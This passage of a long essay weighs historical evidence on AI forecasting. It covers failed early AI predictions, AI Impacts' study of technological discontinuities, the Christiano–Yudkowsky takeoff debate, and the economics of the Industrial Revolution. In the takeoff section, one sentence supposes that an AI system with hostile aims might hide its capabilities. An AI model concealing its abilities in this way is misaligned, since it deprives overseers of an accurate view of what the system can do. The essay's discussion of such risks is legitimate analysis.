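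Haigh's account undermines arguments that both sides of the debate commonly make. If XCON and ChatGPT share little except a label, the failure of expert systems is weak evidence that language models will fail. Enthusiasts also cannot claim that AI always recovers, because the technique that lost favour in 1987 was not the one that succeeded in 2012.

AI's techniques have changed less completely than Haigh's account implies. Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp describe AI as a network of ideas that evolves through cross-fertilisation, according to an announcement of their book by VUB, a university in Brussels (2026). DeepMind's Go program of 2016 combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, the kind of method that Newell and Simon favoured. Laboratories now use logical proof checkers to verify what language models write. A weakness that tree search had in 1973 may therefore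 still matter in a modern system that relies on tree search.

The incentives to make promises have also changed less than the technology. Early AI had few commercial products and depended on a handful of rich sponsors, so researchers had to persuade these sponsors that a spectacular success was close. Galanos interviewed 25 British AI specialists, mostly between 2017 and 2019, and many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funds. Today's laboratories need far more money, which is a reason to distrust the dates their leaders give, whatever technique the laboratories use.

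### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Simon and Newell published the 1957 lecture early in 1958. Its four predictions were unusually specific, so we can say how late they were.

| Prediction, due in 1967 | When it came true | Years late |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1997 | 30 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 at the earliest, 2026 beyond dispute | 29 to 59 |
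| Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | no agreed date | unclear |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | not yet | at least 59 |

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It won largely by examining around 200 million positions a second, and it could only play chess. Simon had expected success at chess to come from programs that reasoned as people do, and to bring general intelligence closer, but Deep Blue fulfilled his prediction without doing either.

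When a computer first proved an important new theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, proved the Robbins conjecture, a question about the algebra of logic that had been open since the 1930s but interested few people outside the specialty. The results of autumn 2026, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the proof of VP ≠ VNP, are important by any standard. Unlike Deep Blue, the models behind the 2026 proofs belong to the same family as the systems that write software and answer letters, so their success in mathematics is better evidence of broad ability than success at chess was.

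When the philosopher William Rapaport asked Simon in 1998 for the source of the chess prediction, Simon replied that he considered the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He was being generous to himself, since a company that had bought computers in 1957 hoping for results by 1967 would have lost its money. But someone who had called the chess and theorem predictions impossible would have been more wrong than Simon.

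His two dated predictions that came true took four to seven times as long as he expected. If the same factor applied to a laboratory leader's promise of some ability in three years, the ability would arrive in 12 to 21 years, less time than electric motors took to transform American factories. This is only a rough illustration, because it rests on two cases and leaves out predictions that never come true, which have no such multiple.

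### Studies that score forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts disagreed widely, and their dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction from both groups was 15 to 25 years from the time of writing, which is soon enough to attract funding but far enough away that few people will remember to check.

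This is good evidence that experts' dates contained little information. It does not show that human-level AI is far away, because people who always predict it in twenty years will eventually be right, even after decades of being wrong. The 95 forecasters were also not typical of the field, since people with strong views are more likely to publish a date. The research group AI Impacts re-examined the data and found that researchers trying to build general AI gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers.

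Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy concluded in 2016 that the best-known early predictions make the field look more optimistic than it was. In 1972 Michie, whose laboratory Lighthill would soon criticise, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Almost all said it would take at least 20 years, and many said 50 or more.

Some recent forecasts have been too cautious. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on four tests. They expected the best system to score about 13 per cent on a set of school competition problems by June 2022, and it scored 50 per cent. Progress was slower than they forecast on only one of the four tests, which measured resistance to doctored images. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent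 past records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

### What a failed promise is evidence of

Critics of AI have also made mistakes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked chess programs in 1965 by recalling that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one, then lost to a program himself in 1967. According to Chess History's *Chess and Computers*, Kasparov told a French magazine in 1989 that the idea of a computer champion was "ridiculous". He lost to Deep Blue eight years later. Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* (2019) said that the next AI winter was already setting in, less than three years before the release of ChatGPT.

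Haigh has also been too sceptical about language models. In early 2025 he reported that he had altered a famous game-show puzzle in six ways and that ChatGPT had given bad advice each time. He argued that a program that builds text one word at a time is unlikely to produce new ideas. His tests exposed a weakness in the model he used, but within two years language models had proved theorems that no person had been able to prove.

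Exaggeration also does not distinguish technologies that fail from those that succeed, since over-optimistic predictions in other areas of computing, such as graphics, eventually came true. Suppose that half of all heavily promoted technologies eventually deliver, and that promoters exaggerated the early prospects of 90 per cent of those that did and all of those that did not. Learning that promoters exaggerated a technology's prospects should then lower our estimate of the chance that it will deliver from 50 per cent to about 47.

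Decades of failure are stronger evidence against AI's promises than early exaggeration is. In 2005, after half a century in which methods that worked well in the laboratory had mostly failed outside it, people had good reason to doubt the next promise. Today's systems have millions of paying users and have passed many of the tests that earlier ones failed, so doubting the next promise now requires evidence about these systems, such as tasks on which they have stopped improving.

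Simon's boldest claim, that machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation well before 1985, has still not come true. Yet Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, found that the essay containing it had predicted the division of work between people and computers remarkably well. Simon expected people to keep their advantage in flexible problem-solving, using their hands and senses, and moving over rough ground. Langlois thought it would still make economic sense to build narrow machines and leave judgment to people. Language models are a serious challenge to that view, because people already use the same model to draft contracts and write software. Of the abilities Simon listed, flexible problem-solving is where these models now compete with people most directly.

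## How often technology jumps ahead of its trend

The continuity argument relies on the claim that technology rarely leaps ahead of its trend. Testing that claim requires measurements of the technologies themselves, whereas failed promises about AI only show what people expected. The main evidence comes from AI Impacts, the research group that also re-examined old forecasts of human-level AI. Katja Grace and three colleagues there, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, spent several years looking for discontinuities, which are jumps that put a technology many years ahead of its earlier trend on some measure.

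They asked the public for suspected cases and, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, offered between $50 and $500 for strong ones. They collected about ninety suggestions, looked for historical data, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the firing rate of guns.

### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation. The researchers choose a measure, work out how fast it had been improving, and estimate how long the latest improvement would have taken at the old speed. They then subtract the time it really took:

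jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ yearly progress − years since the old record

In their example, a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate those 200 units would have taken 100 years, and only five have passed, so the jump is 95 years. If the measure had instead been stuck at 600 for a century before reaching 800, the jump would be zero, because the invention would only have returned the measure to its old trend.

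Many technologies improve by a steady percentage rather than a steady amount. For these, the researchers measure a jump in years by multiplying the number of doublings it represents by the time each doubling used to take. They call a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. They also judge whether each jump is "robust", meaning clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the earlier trend. If the past figures are few or erratic, a record that is a century ahead of the best guess may not be very surprising.

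### Nuclear weapons

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. According to Grace (2020), the best rating rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500.

Explosives improved from about 0.5 to 2 points in a thousand years, which is one doubling every 500 years. At that pace, the jump to 4,500 with nuclear weapons, about 11 more doublings, would have taken some 5,600 years. On a linear trend of 1.5 points per thousand years, it would have taken 3 million years. Both estimates use rounded figures. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, by AI Impacts, uses more exact data and puts the exponential estimate at about 7,000 years. The jump is enormous on either trend, though the linear estimate is several hundred times longer.

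Early atomic bombs may not have made explosive power any cheaper. AI Impacts estimates that a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 2014 dollars. The same explosive power from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, counting only the cost of making one more bomb, or $111,000 including a share of the development cost. The comparison is rough, and it favours TNT because it leaves out the cost of the rest of an ordinary bomb.

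The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, also found that nuclear bombing and firebombing had comparable costs during the war. He estimated that by 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred nuclear bombs, they could kill for about a tenth of the cost of firebombing, so the change in cost took several years. Christiano still considers the case for a jump much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, and he thinks a four-year lead in them was enough to be decisive. The United States had such a lead, from July 1945 to August 1949, but did not use it to dominate the Soviet Union. Readers who replied to him attributed this to the small number of bombs and the slow aircraft that carried them.

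### Ten jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until its results were complete in 2020, lists ten events that produced a large, robust jump:

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
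| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
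| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one large, robust jump. (Grace's post announcing the results gives the number of trends as both 37 and 38.) On average a trend had a 0.1 per cent chance of such a jump in any given year, yet these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all progress.

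The last two figures don't conflict, because they answer different questions. Suppose a measure takes a thousand years to rise from 0 to 100, and 14 of those points come in a single day. A year picked at random has a one in a thousand chance of containing the jump, but a level picked at random has a 14 per cent chance of having been passed during it. A government should start from the first figure if it wants to know whether AI will leap ahead next year, and from the second if it wants to know whether AI will reach a particular ability by a leap, whenever that happens.

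Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends in which they suspected jumps. If 50 out of 1,000 trends contained a jump, and people suggested 30 of those 50 but only 60 of the other 950, a third of the suggestions would contain a jump, although only 5 per cent of all trends did. AI Impacts therefore describes its results as a "loose upper bound". The researchers could also follow some trends for only part of their history, which causes a smaller error in the other direction. Grace thought afterwards that jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

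### Why jumps happen

Sometimes there is no physical process between a weak effect and a much stronger one. Grace (2015) explains in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and no fuel lies in between. Engineers also couldn't easily have started with a weak bomb and improved it, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. One reader objected that very small nuclear weapons exist, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had the power of about 10 tons of TNT. But that was still far more than a chemical explosive of the same weight could deliver.

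High-temperature superconductors also depended on a new physical effect. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule this out at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected ceramic that worked at around that temperature, and the next year a related material worked above 90 degrees on the same scale.

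A second kind of jump occurs when a steadily improving technology becomes good enough for a new task. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at up to about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner six years later. An Atlantic crossing at that speed would have been only slightly ahead of its time, but early aircraft could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. By 1919 they could, and the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner. The Atlantic speed record therefore reflected sixteen years of ordinary improvement in aircraft speed all at once. AI Impacts' chart of airspeed records shows no jump of more than ten years' progress until 1956.

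Someone watching the right trends could have predicted the jump in missile speed. A missile that coasts most of the way must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the fastest aircraft on AI Impacts' list for that route flew at 288 knots. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, so once a rocket could cross the ocean, it was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin.

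Other jumps happened because one person or government was unusually ambitious. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. In the First World War, Germany shelled Paris with the Paris Gun, which fired shells about 25 miles high. The previous record Grace knew of was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate, its shells were small, and it was meant mainly to frighten people. Engineers could perhaps have built something like it earlier if anyone had wanted one.

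Neglect, like ambition, can let a technology jump ahead of its trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* contrasts aircraft with guns. Many gunsmiths improved guns over centuries, starting with weapons worse than crossbows, so no single maker could get far ahead. Few people were working on powered flight around 1900, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Most technologies combine many small inventions, and an engineer who lacks one of them can usually still make something almost as good. This is the best general reason to expect smooth progress in crowded fields, and AI is now very crowded.

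### Famous inventions that did not jump

AI Impacts found no large, robust jump from several inventions that people often call revolutionary. The price of books fell steeply after printing arrived, but it had fallen about as steeply not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest shortly before penicillin came into wide use. An earlier drug already worked but was unpleasant, and penicillin's main advantage was that patients could bear to take it. Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, which removed the seeds from cotton, may have put the amount one worker could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the figures for older gins are too poor to be sure.

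The study included two AI trends. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012 and helped start the present AI boom, was only a few years ahead of its trend. That is a weak test, because the contest was just two years old and there was hardly any trend to compare it with.

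Printing still changed Europe by speeding up the growth of book production. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled about every 104 years before printing and every 43 years after it. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace fairly sharply at some point. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. In 14 of those 15 trends, at least one change coincided with a jump, though many of the jumps were small or uncertain, and Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

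Progress in explosives sped up even more. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), the best weapons were 4,500 times as powerful as TNT in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960. Their power doubled every eighteen months over that period, whereas a doubling had previously taken about 500 years. Not every jump begins a faster trend. The great pyramids of Egypt were a jump in building height, but after they were finished nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Still, if AI did jump, it would be risky to assume that progress would then return to its old pace.

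### What the choice of measure does to the count

The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words, so the jump of 2,085 years applies only to short messages. The size of a jump can depend just as heavily on the curve fitted to past progress. AI Impacts normally assumes that progress is linear or exponential, but British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, on which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead instead of 400.

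Large jumps were also much more common in single features of a product than in its overall performance. AI Impacts calls a measure a "feature" if it captures only one desirable thing about a product, such as the size of a ship, and a "performance proxy" if it is close to the product's purpose, such as the cotton one worker can clean in a day. The 16 features had an average of two large jumps each, counting uncertain ones, while the six performance proxies had none. Six is a small number, but if large jumps had been as common in performance proxies as in the whole collection, there would be only about a one in twenty chance of finding none. Builders can usually improve one feature by sacrificing others, as the makers of the Paris Gun did with accuracy, but it is much harder to suddenly improve the whole product.

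Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them harder to find in fast-moving technologies. When explosives were doubling in power every 500 years, one that was 15 per cent better than the last would have been a century ahead of the trend. If a technology doubles every year, an overnight tenfold improvement puts it little more than three years ahead, which is too small to count even as a moderate jump. To be ten years ahead, it would have to improve a thousandfold. This may partly explain why so few recent technologies are on the list. It is also a serious problem for anyone applying the results to AI, because three years could be all the time a government had to prepare.

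### Yudkowsky against Christiano

In late 2021, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had the longest argument about whether AI will jump ahead of its trend. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades. Scott Alexander summarised the argument in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

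Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one that is still impressive enough to change the world. He expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He still gave a sudden takeoff about a one in three chance.

Yudkowsky replies that the slightly worse version may be of almost no use. The Wright brothers succeeded by building the first aircraft that flew, rather than a bigger version of the last one that failed. He also thinks progress often looks smooth only to people who already know what to measure. Alexander illustrates this with an AI system whose intelligence triples every year on a scale that nobody can read directly. A minor journal publishes a paper about the system in the year it rises from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it rises from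 66 to 200, although the rate of improvement has not changed. Regulators might also keep useful early systems off the market, and a system with hostile aims might hide what it could do. In either case, the public would see little until very late.

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a sudden jump is human evolution. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys but did not achieve much more, while humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees and built spacecraft. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for anything that makes their products more useful, so they should find such changes early. Alexander thought this was a good reason not to rely much on the chimpanzee example.

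AI Impacts' results support part of each position. Christiano would expect the smooth progress in product performance in fields where many people compete to improve what customers want. Yudkowsky would expect the jump in Atlantic crossings, because steady improvement in one thing produced a leap in another. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI has an equivalent of the 1,600-mile flight, an ability that is nearly worthless until it is complete. One candidate is doing AI research without human help. Grace notes that when Yudkowsky compares AI with nuclear technology, he usually means a nuclear pile, which goes from inert to extremely reactive with slightly more fuel, rather than the jump in the power of bombs.

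Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to settle their disagreement with a bet, because each thought his own view fitted the AI progress of the time. Christiano expected a series of coding assistants that would be poor at first and gradually improve, which fairly describes the years since 2021, but Yudkowsky's view did not rule this out.

### AI since 2020

As of its March 2021 update, the AI Impacts (2015) study still included only two AI trends, chess and image labelling, and neither covers modern language models. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) offers a way to detect an increase in AI's rate of growth, which can happen with or without a jump.

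AI Impacts' method is hard to apply to modern AI. It needs at least two earlier records, so a new kind of ability cannot count as a jump. Most test scores also stop at 100 per cent, so when a model reaches the maximum, its score doesn't show whether it improved slightly or enormously. Forecasters badly underestimated AI's 2022 score on school competition problems, but the test was about a year old, so there was no long trend to compare the result with.

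A given technology is unlikely to leap a century ahead of its trend in a given year, especially on a measure that many people are trying to improve. Discontinuities are rare in that sense, but technology can still change abruptly, and more than a third of the trends sped up sharply at some point. AI could also advance dangerously fast without any jump. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. He compares this to the face of Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

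## The Industrial Revolution as a change in the growth rate

The Industrial Revolution, in which Britain moved from farming and handwork to factories and steam power between about 1760 and 1850, is the largest break that economic historians can measure with any confidence. Since the 1980s most specialists have thought it was much slower than its name suggests, which makes it a weaker precedent for the idea that AI will overturn the economy within a few years.

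### The older picture and the revision

Earlier textbooks described a take-off, in which a few inventions in cotton, iron and steam set off a surge in output within a generation. Antràs and Voth (2000), in *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution*, show how the growth estimates supporting this account were revised down. The table gives average annual growth in per cent.

| Estimate | Output, 1760–1800 | Output, 1801–31 | Total factor productivity, 1760–1800 | Total factor productivity, 1801–31 |
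|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein (1981) | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Nicholas Crafts (1985) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Crafts and Knick Harley (1992) | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Feinstein's figures imply that the same labour and capital would have produced nearly 50 per cent more in 1831 than in 1801, while Crafts and Harley's imply only about 11 per cent more.

Crafts found that earlier economists had used an unsuitable price index to adjust for inflation, which overstated growth. Harley found that the standard index of industrial production gave cotton far too much weight. Suppose cotton output rises twentyfold while all other industries double. If cotton makes up 6 per cent of industry at the start, total output roughly triples. If cotton is wrongly given a weight of 12 per cent, output seems to quadruple. Cotton and iron changed very quickly, but they were too small to speed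 up growth in the whole economy until the middle of the nineteenth century.

Antràs and Voth checked Crafts and Harley's revision using different records. If a country gets more out of the same resources, somebody must be earning more, so they measured productivity through wages, rents and the return on capital. They found almost no productivity growth between 1770 and 1800 and faster growth after that, which supports the revision. But both methods assume competitive markets, so if that assumption is wrong, both estimates will be wrong by the same amount.

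The best-known reply is Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson's *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990). As Antràs and Voth summarise their argument, Berg and Hudson distrusted national totals and pointed to changes that the totals leave out: faster population growth, regional specialisation, new ways of organising work, and the employment of women and children. National totals can hide rapid growth in one region. If a district with 5 per cent of the economy grows by 4 per cent a year and the rest grows by 0.5 per cent, the national rate is under 0.7 per cent, even if life in that district has changed completely.

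Other critics disputed the figures themselves. R. V. Jackson gave more weight to fast-growing industries and found that industrial growth had sped up as early as the 1780s. Peter Temin argued that if only cotton and iron had become more efficient, Britain should have begun importing most other manufactures, yet it kept exporting them. Crafts and Harley answered that a less rigid model of trade could reconcile efficiency gains concentrated in those two industries with the continued exports. Their view has largely prevailed, and Kedrosky's essay *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* opens by saying that the gradualists won the debate two decades earlier.

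### How little steam added, and how late

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), Crafts measured how much steam, the period's most famous invention, added to growth. He multiplied the growth in steam power per worker by steam engines' share of national income, then added the savings from cheaper power. Between 1850 and 1870, for example, steam power per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year and engines earned 1.2 per cent of national income, so the extra steam power added about 0.06 percentage points a year to growth. Cheaper power added about another 0.06, and railways added 0.26. The table gives steam's contributions to growth in output per worker, in percentage points a year.

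| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none yet | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none yet | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The cumulative totals imply that steam had raised British output per worker by about 1 per cent by 1830 and by a little over 20 per cent by 1910. Its effect was greatest 80 to 100 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, about twice the delay economists usually give for electricity.

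Early steam engines were expensive to run. Engines before Watt's burned 30 pounds of coal to do work that required 12.5 pounds with his engine, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. Many mill owners were better off with a water wheel, and in 1830 Britain still had as much water power as steam power, 160,000 horsepower of each. By 1870 it had nine times as much steam power as water power, though mines and cotton mills used almost half of the steam power.

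Crafts's method does not show how much slower growth would have been without steam, and it leaves out other inventions that steam prompted. He thought this omission was trivial before 1850, because engineers had first developed the main advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power, but possibly important later. Steam also replaced wood and horse fodder, which take land to grow. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) attribute much of the speed-up in British output to the falling importance of land, which they link to steam and count separately from productivity.

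Crafts's figures are strong evidence that even a major technology can take most of a century to have a large effect on productivity, but they cover only one case, and a slow one. By the same kind of accounting, computers and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. During those years Solow remarked that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts suggested that the real puzzle was why people had expected so much.

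### Slow years and a fast century

The revised figures are compatible with an enormous change, because small differences in growth compound. Crafts puts British growth at 0.6 per cent a year in 1760–80 and 2.4 per cent in 1831–73. After one year, an economy that starts at 100 reaches 100.6 at the first rate and 102.4 at the second, a difference that one bad harvest could hide. After a century, it reaches 182 at the first rate and about 1,070 at the second.

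Compounding Crafts's growth rates from 1760 to 1873 gives a sevenfold rise in British output. At the 1760s rate, output would only have doubled. The workforce more than tripled over the same period, so output per worker roughly doubled. No single year marks the change, but Britain in 1873 had a different kind of economy from Britain in 1760.

Historians also disagree about when growth began. Bouscasse and colleagues dated it using wages and population. Between 1300 and 1450 plagues halved the English population, and wages rose because each worker had more land. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Better techniques would have let the same number of people earn more, so productivity can hardly have improved in between. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it did not grow at all before 1600, grew by 2 per cent a decade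 from 1600 to 1800, a rate that would double it in about 350 years, and grew by 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860, which would double it in about 140. Other economists have found slow growth in income per person from 1270 onwards, which would make the break less sharp.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, found in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) that three periods of steady exponential growth fitted estimates of world output over two million years well. His later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives rounded figures. The foraging economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, and each transition took less time than the previous economy took to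 double.

Hanson wrote that if a third transition followed the same pattern, the world economy would soon double every week to a month. But speeding up today's 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 times gives three weeks to three months. His shorter times match his earlier paper, whose preferred model treats the shift to industry as unfinished and has the economy doubling every 6.3 years once it is complete. He thought the most likely cause would be machines able to do most mental work, because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and no improvement to a smaller part of the economy could speed up the whole so much.

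Hanson's forecasts depend heavily on which formula he fits to the data. A second model, which fitted almost as well, gave possible doubling times for the next economy ranging from under three weeks to four years. A four-year doubling time would mean growth of about 19 per cent a year, only about twice as fast as China grew in its best decades. The dates are also uncertain. His preferred model implied that the next transition should already have come in 1976 or 1996, or would come in 2072 if he used the growth of animal brains as the comparison. When he fitted that model only to data up to 1900, it put the arrival of the industrial economy forty years later than when he used the full data. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster economy within a century.

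### Two transitions and poor data

Hanson has only two economic transitions to learn from, and two cases cannot show that there will be a third. The factors by which growth sped up in the two transitions also differ by a factor of four.

The early figures are less reliable than a smooth curve suggests. Hanson's series has only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC, and the output figures for early periods are mostly population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced one widely used set of numbers, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Errors in such figures can greatly change the estimated growth rate. If the world's population grew from 200 million in AD 1 to 450 million in 1500, its doubling time was about 1,300 years. If it started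 at 300 million instead, its doubling time was about 2,600 years.

Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that the evidence fits a one-off change at least as well as a long acceleration. Paul Christiano agreed that the data before 1500 were very noisy, but argued that a model with three separate growth rates should fit better than a smooth curve even if it is wrong, because it has more adjustable parameters. He also said that the model fits badly after 1500, when the data are best.

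*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (David Roodman, 2020) presents the main smooth alternative. In its model, the growth rate rises as the economy grows, so each doubling of output takes roughly two thirds as long as the last. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 13 and the one after that about 9, and infinitely many doublings fit into 60 years. When the model is fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047.

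Roodman does not expect this to happen. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. A similar curve published in 1960 projected that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Hanson notes that such curves soon became notorious as warnings against taking a model too literally. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and that these may all be in the past. Output in 1820 was surprisingly high by the standard of his own model, as it would be if the industrial revolution were a distinct episode.

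A third curve also fits the data. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than a constant percentage, and that this amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between steps, the percentage rate slowly falls. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* adds that growth over the past half-century has been far slower than the long-run acceleration would imply. Because three such different curves all fit the data, forecasters cannot use any of them to predict when the next change will come or how fast it would be. But the well-measured part of the record does show that growth rates can rise severalfold and stay there, so forecasters have no good reason to treat 2 per cent a year as a law.

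### The comparison with AI in 2025 and 2026

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining how technological progress led to sustained growth, has long been optimistic about technology. In 2015 he and two colleagues reviewed earlier fears that machines would end work. They found that machines had not caused lasting mass unemployment, although many workers had suffered while the economy adjusted.

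British wages stagnated in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this to rapid population growth, which held wages down even as productivity rose. Writers on AI often cite the stagnation as a warning that the owners of new machines may keep the gains, but if the population explanation is right, the episode is weak evidence of what automation does to pay.

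Many economists now take the comparison with industrialisation seriously. On 13 July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates. According to Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the four-sentence letter says that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The letter includes large-scale job losses among the risks and big gains in living standards among the opportunities.

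The letter's claim is less extravagant than it sounds, because the Industrial Revolution was slow. Britain took 113 years to double its output per worker. Doubling it in 20 years would require growth of about 3.5 per cent a year, a rate American manufacturers came close to for three decades after 1919. Doubling it in ten years would require about 7 per cent a year, which no country already using the best available technology has sustained. Even 7 per cent is far below the rate Hanson's pattern implies.

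The letter contains no estimate, only claims about what AI "may" and "could" do, so economists with very different forecasts could sign it. Daron Acemoglu, one of the Nobel laureates, had estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1 per cent in total over ten years. Some signatories work for AI companies, and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic. The signatures show that economists take the possibility seriously, but they are not evidence of how fast AI will change the economy.

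Korinek said that steam, electricity and computers "each gave societies decades to adapt" and that AI may allow only a few years. Britain appointed its first professional factory inspectors in 1833, about sixty years after Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford. Wright (2026), in *Economists Are Comparing the AI Boom to the Industrial Revolution*, notes that other harms of industrialisation, such as carbon in the atmosphere, remain.

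## Which past cases AI should be compared with

The economists who signed the July 2026 letter compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity and the internet, and people who remember expert systems compare it with earlier AI. These comparisons lead to very different forecasts. Learning more about any one of these histories will not show which comparison to rely on, so forecasters need some other way to choose.

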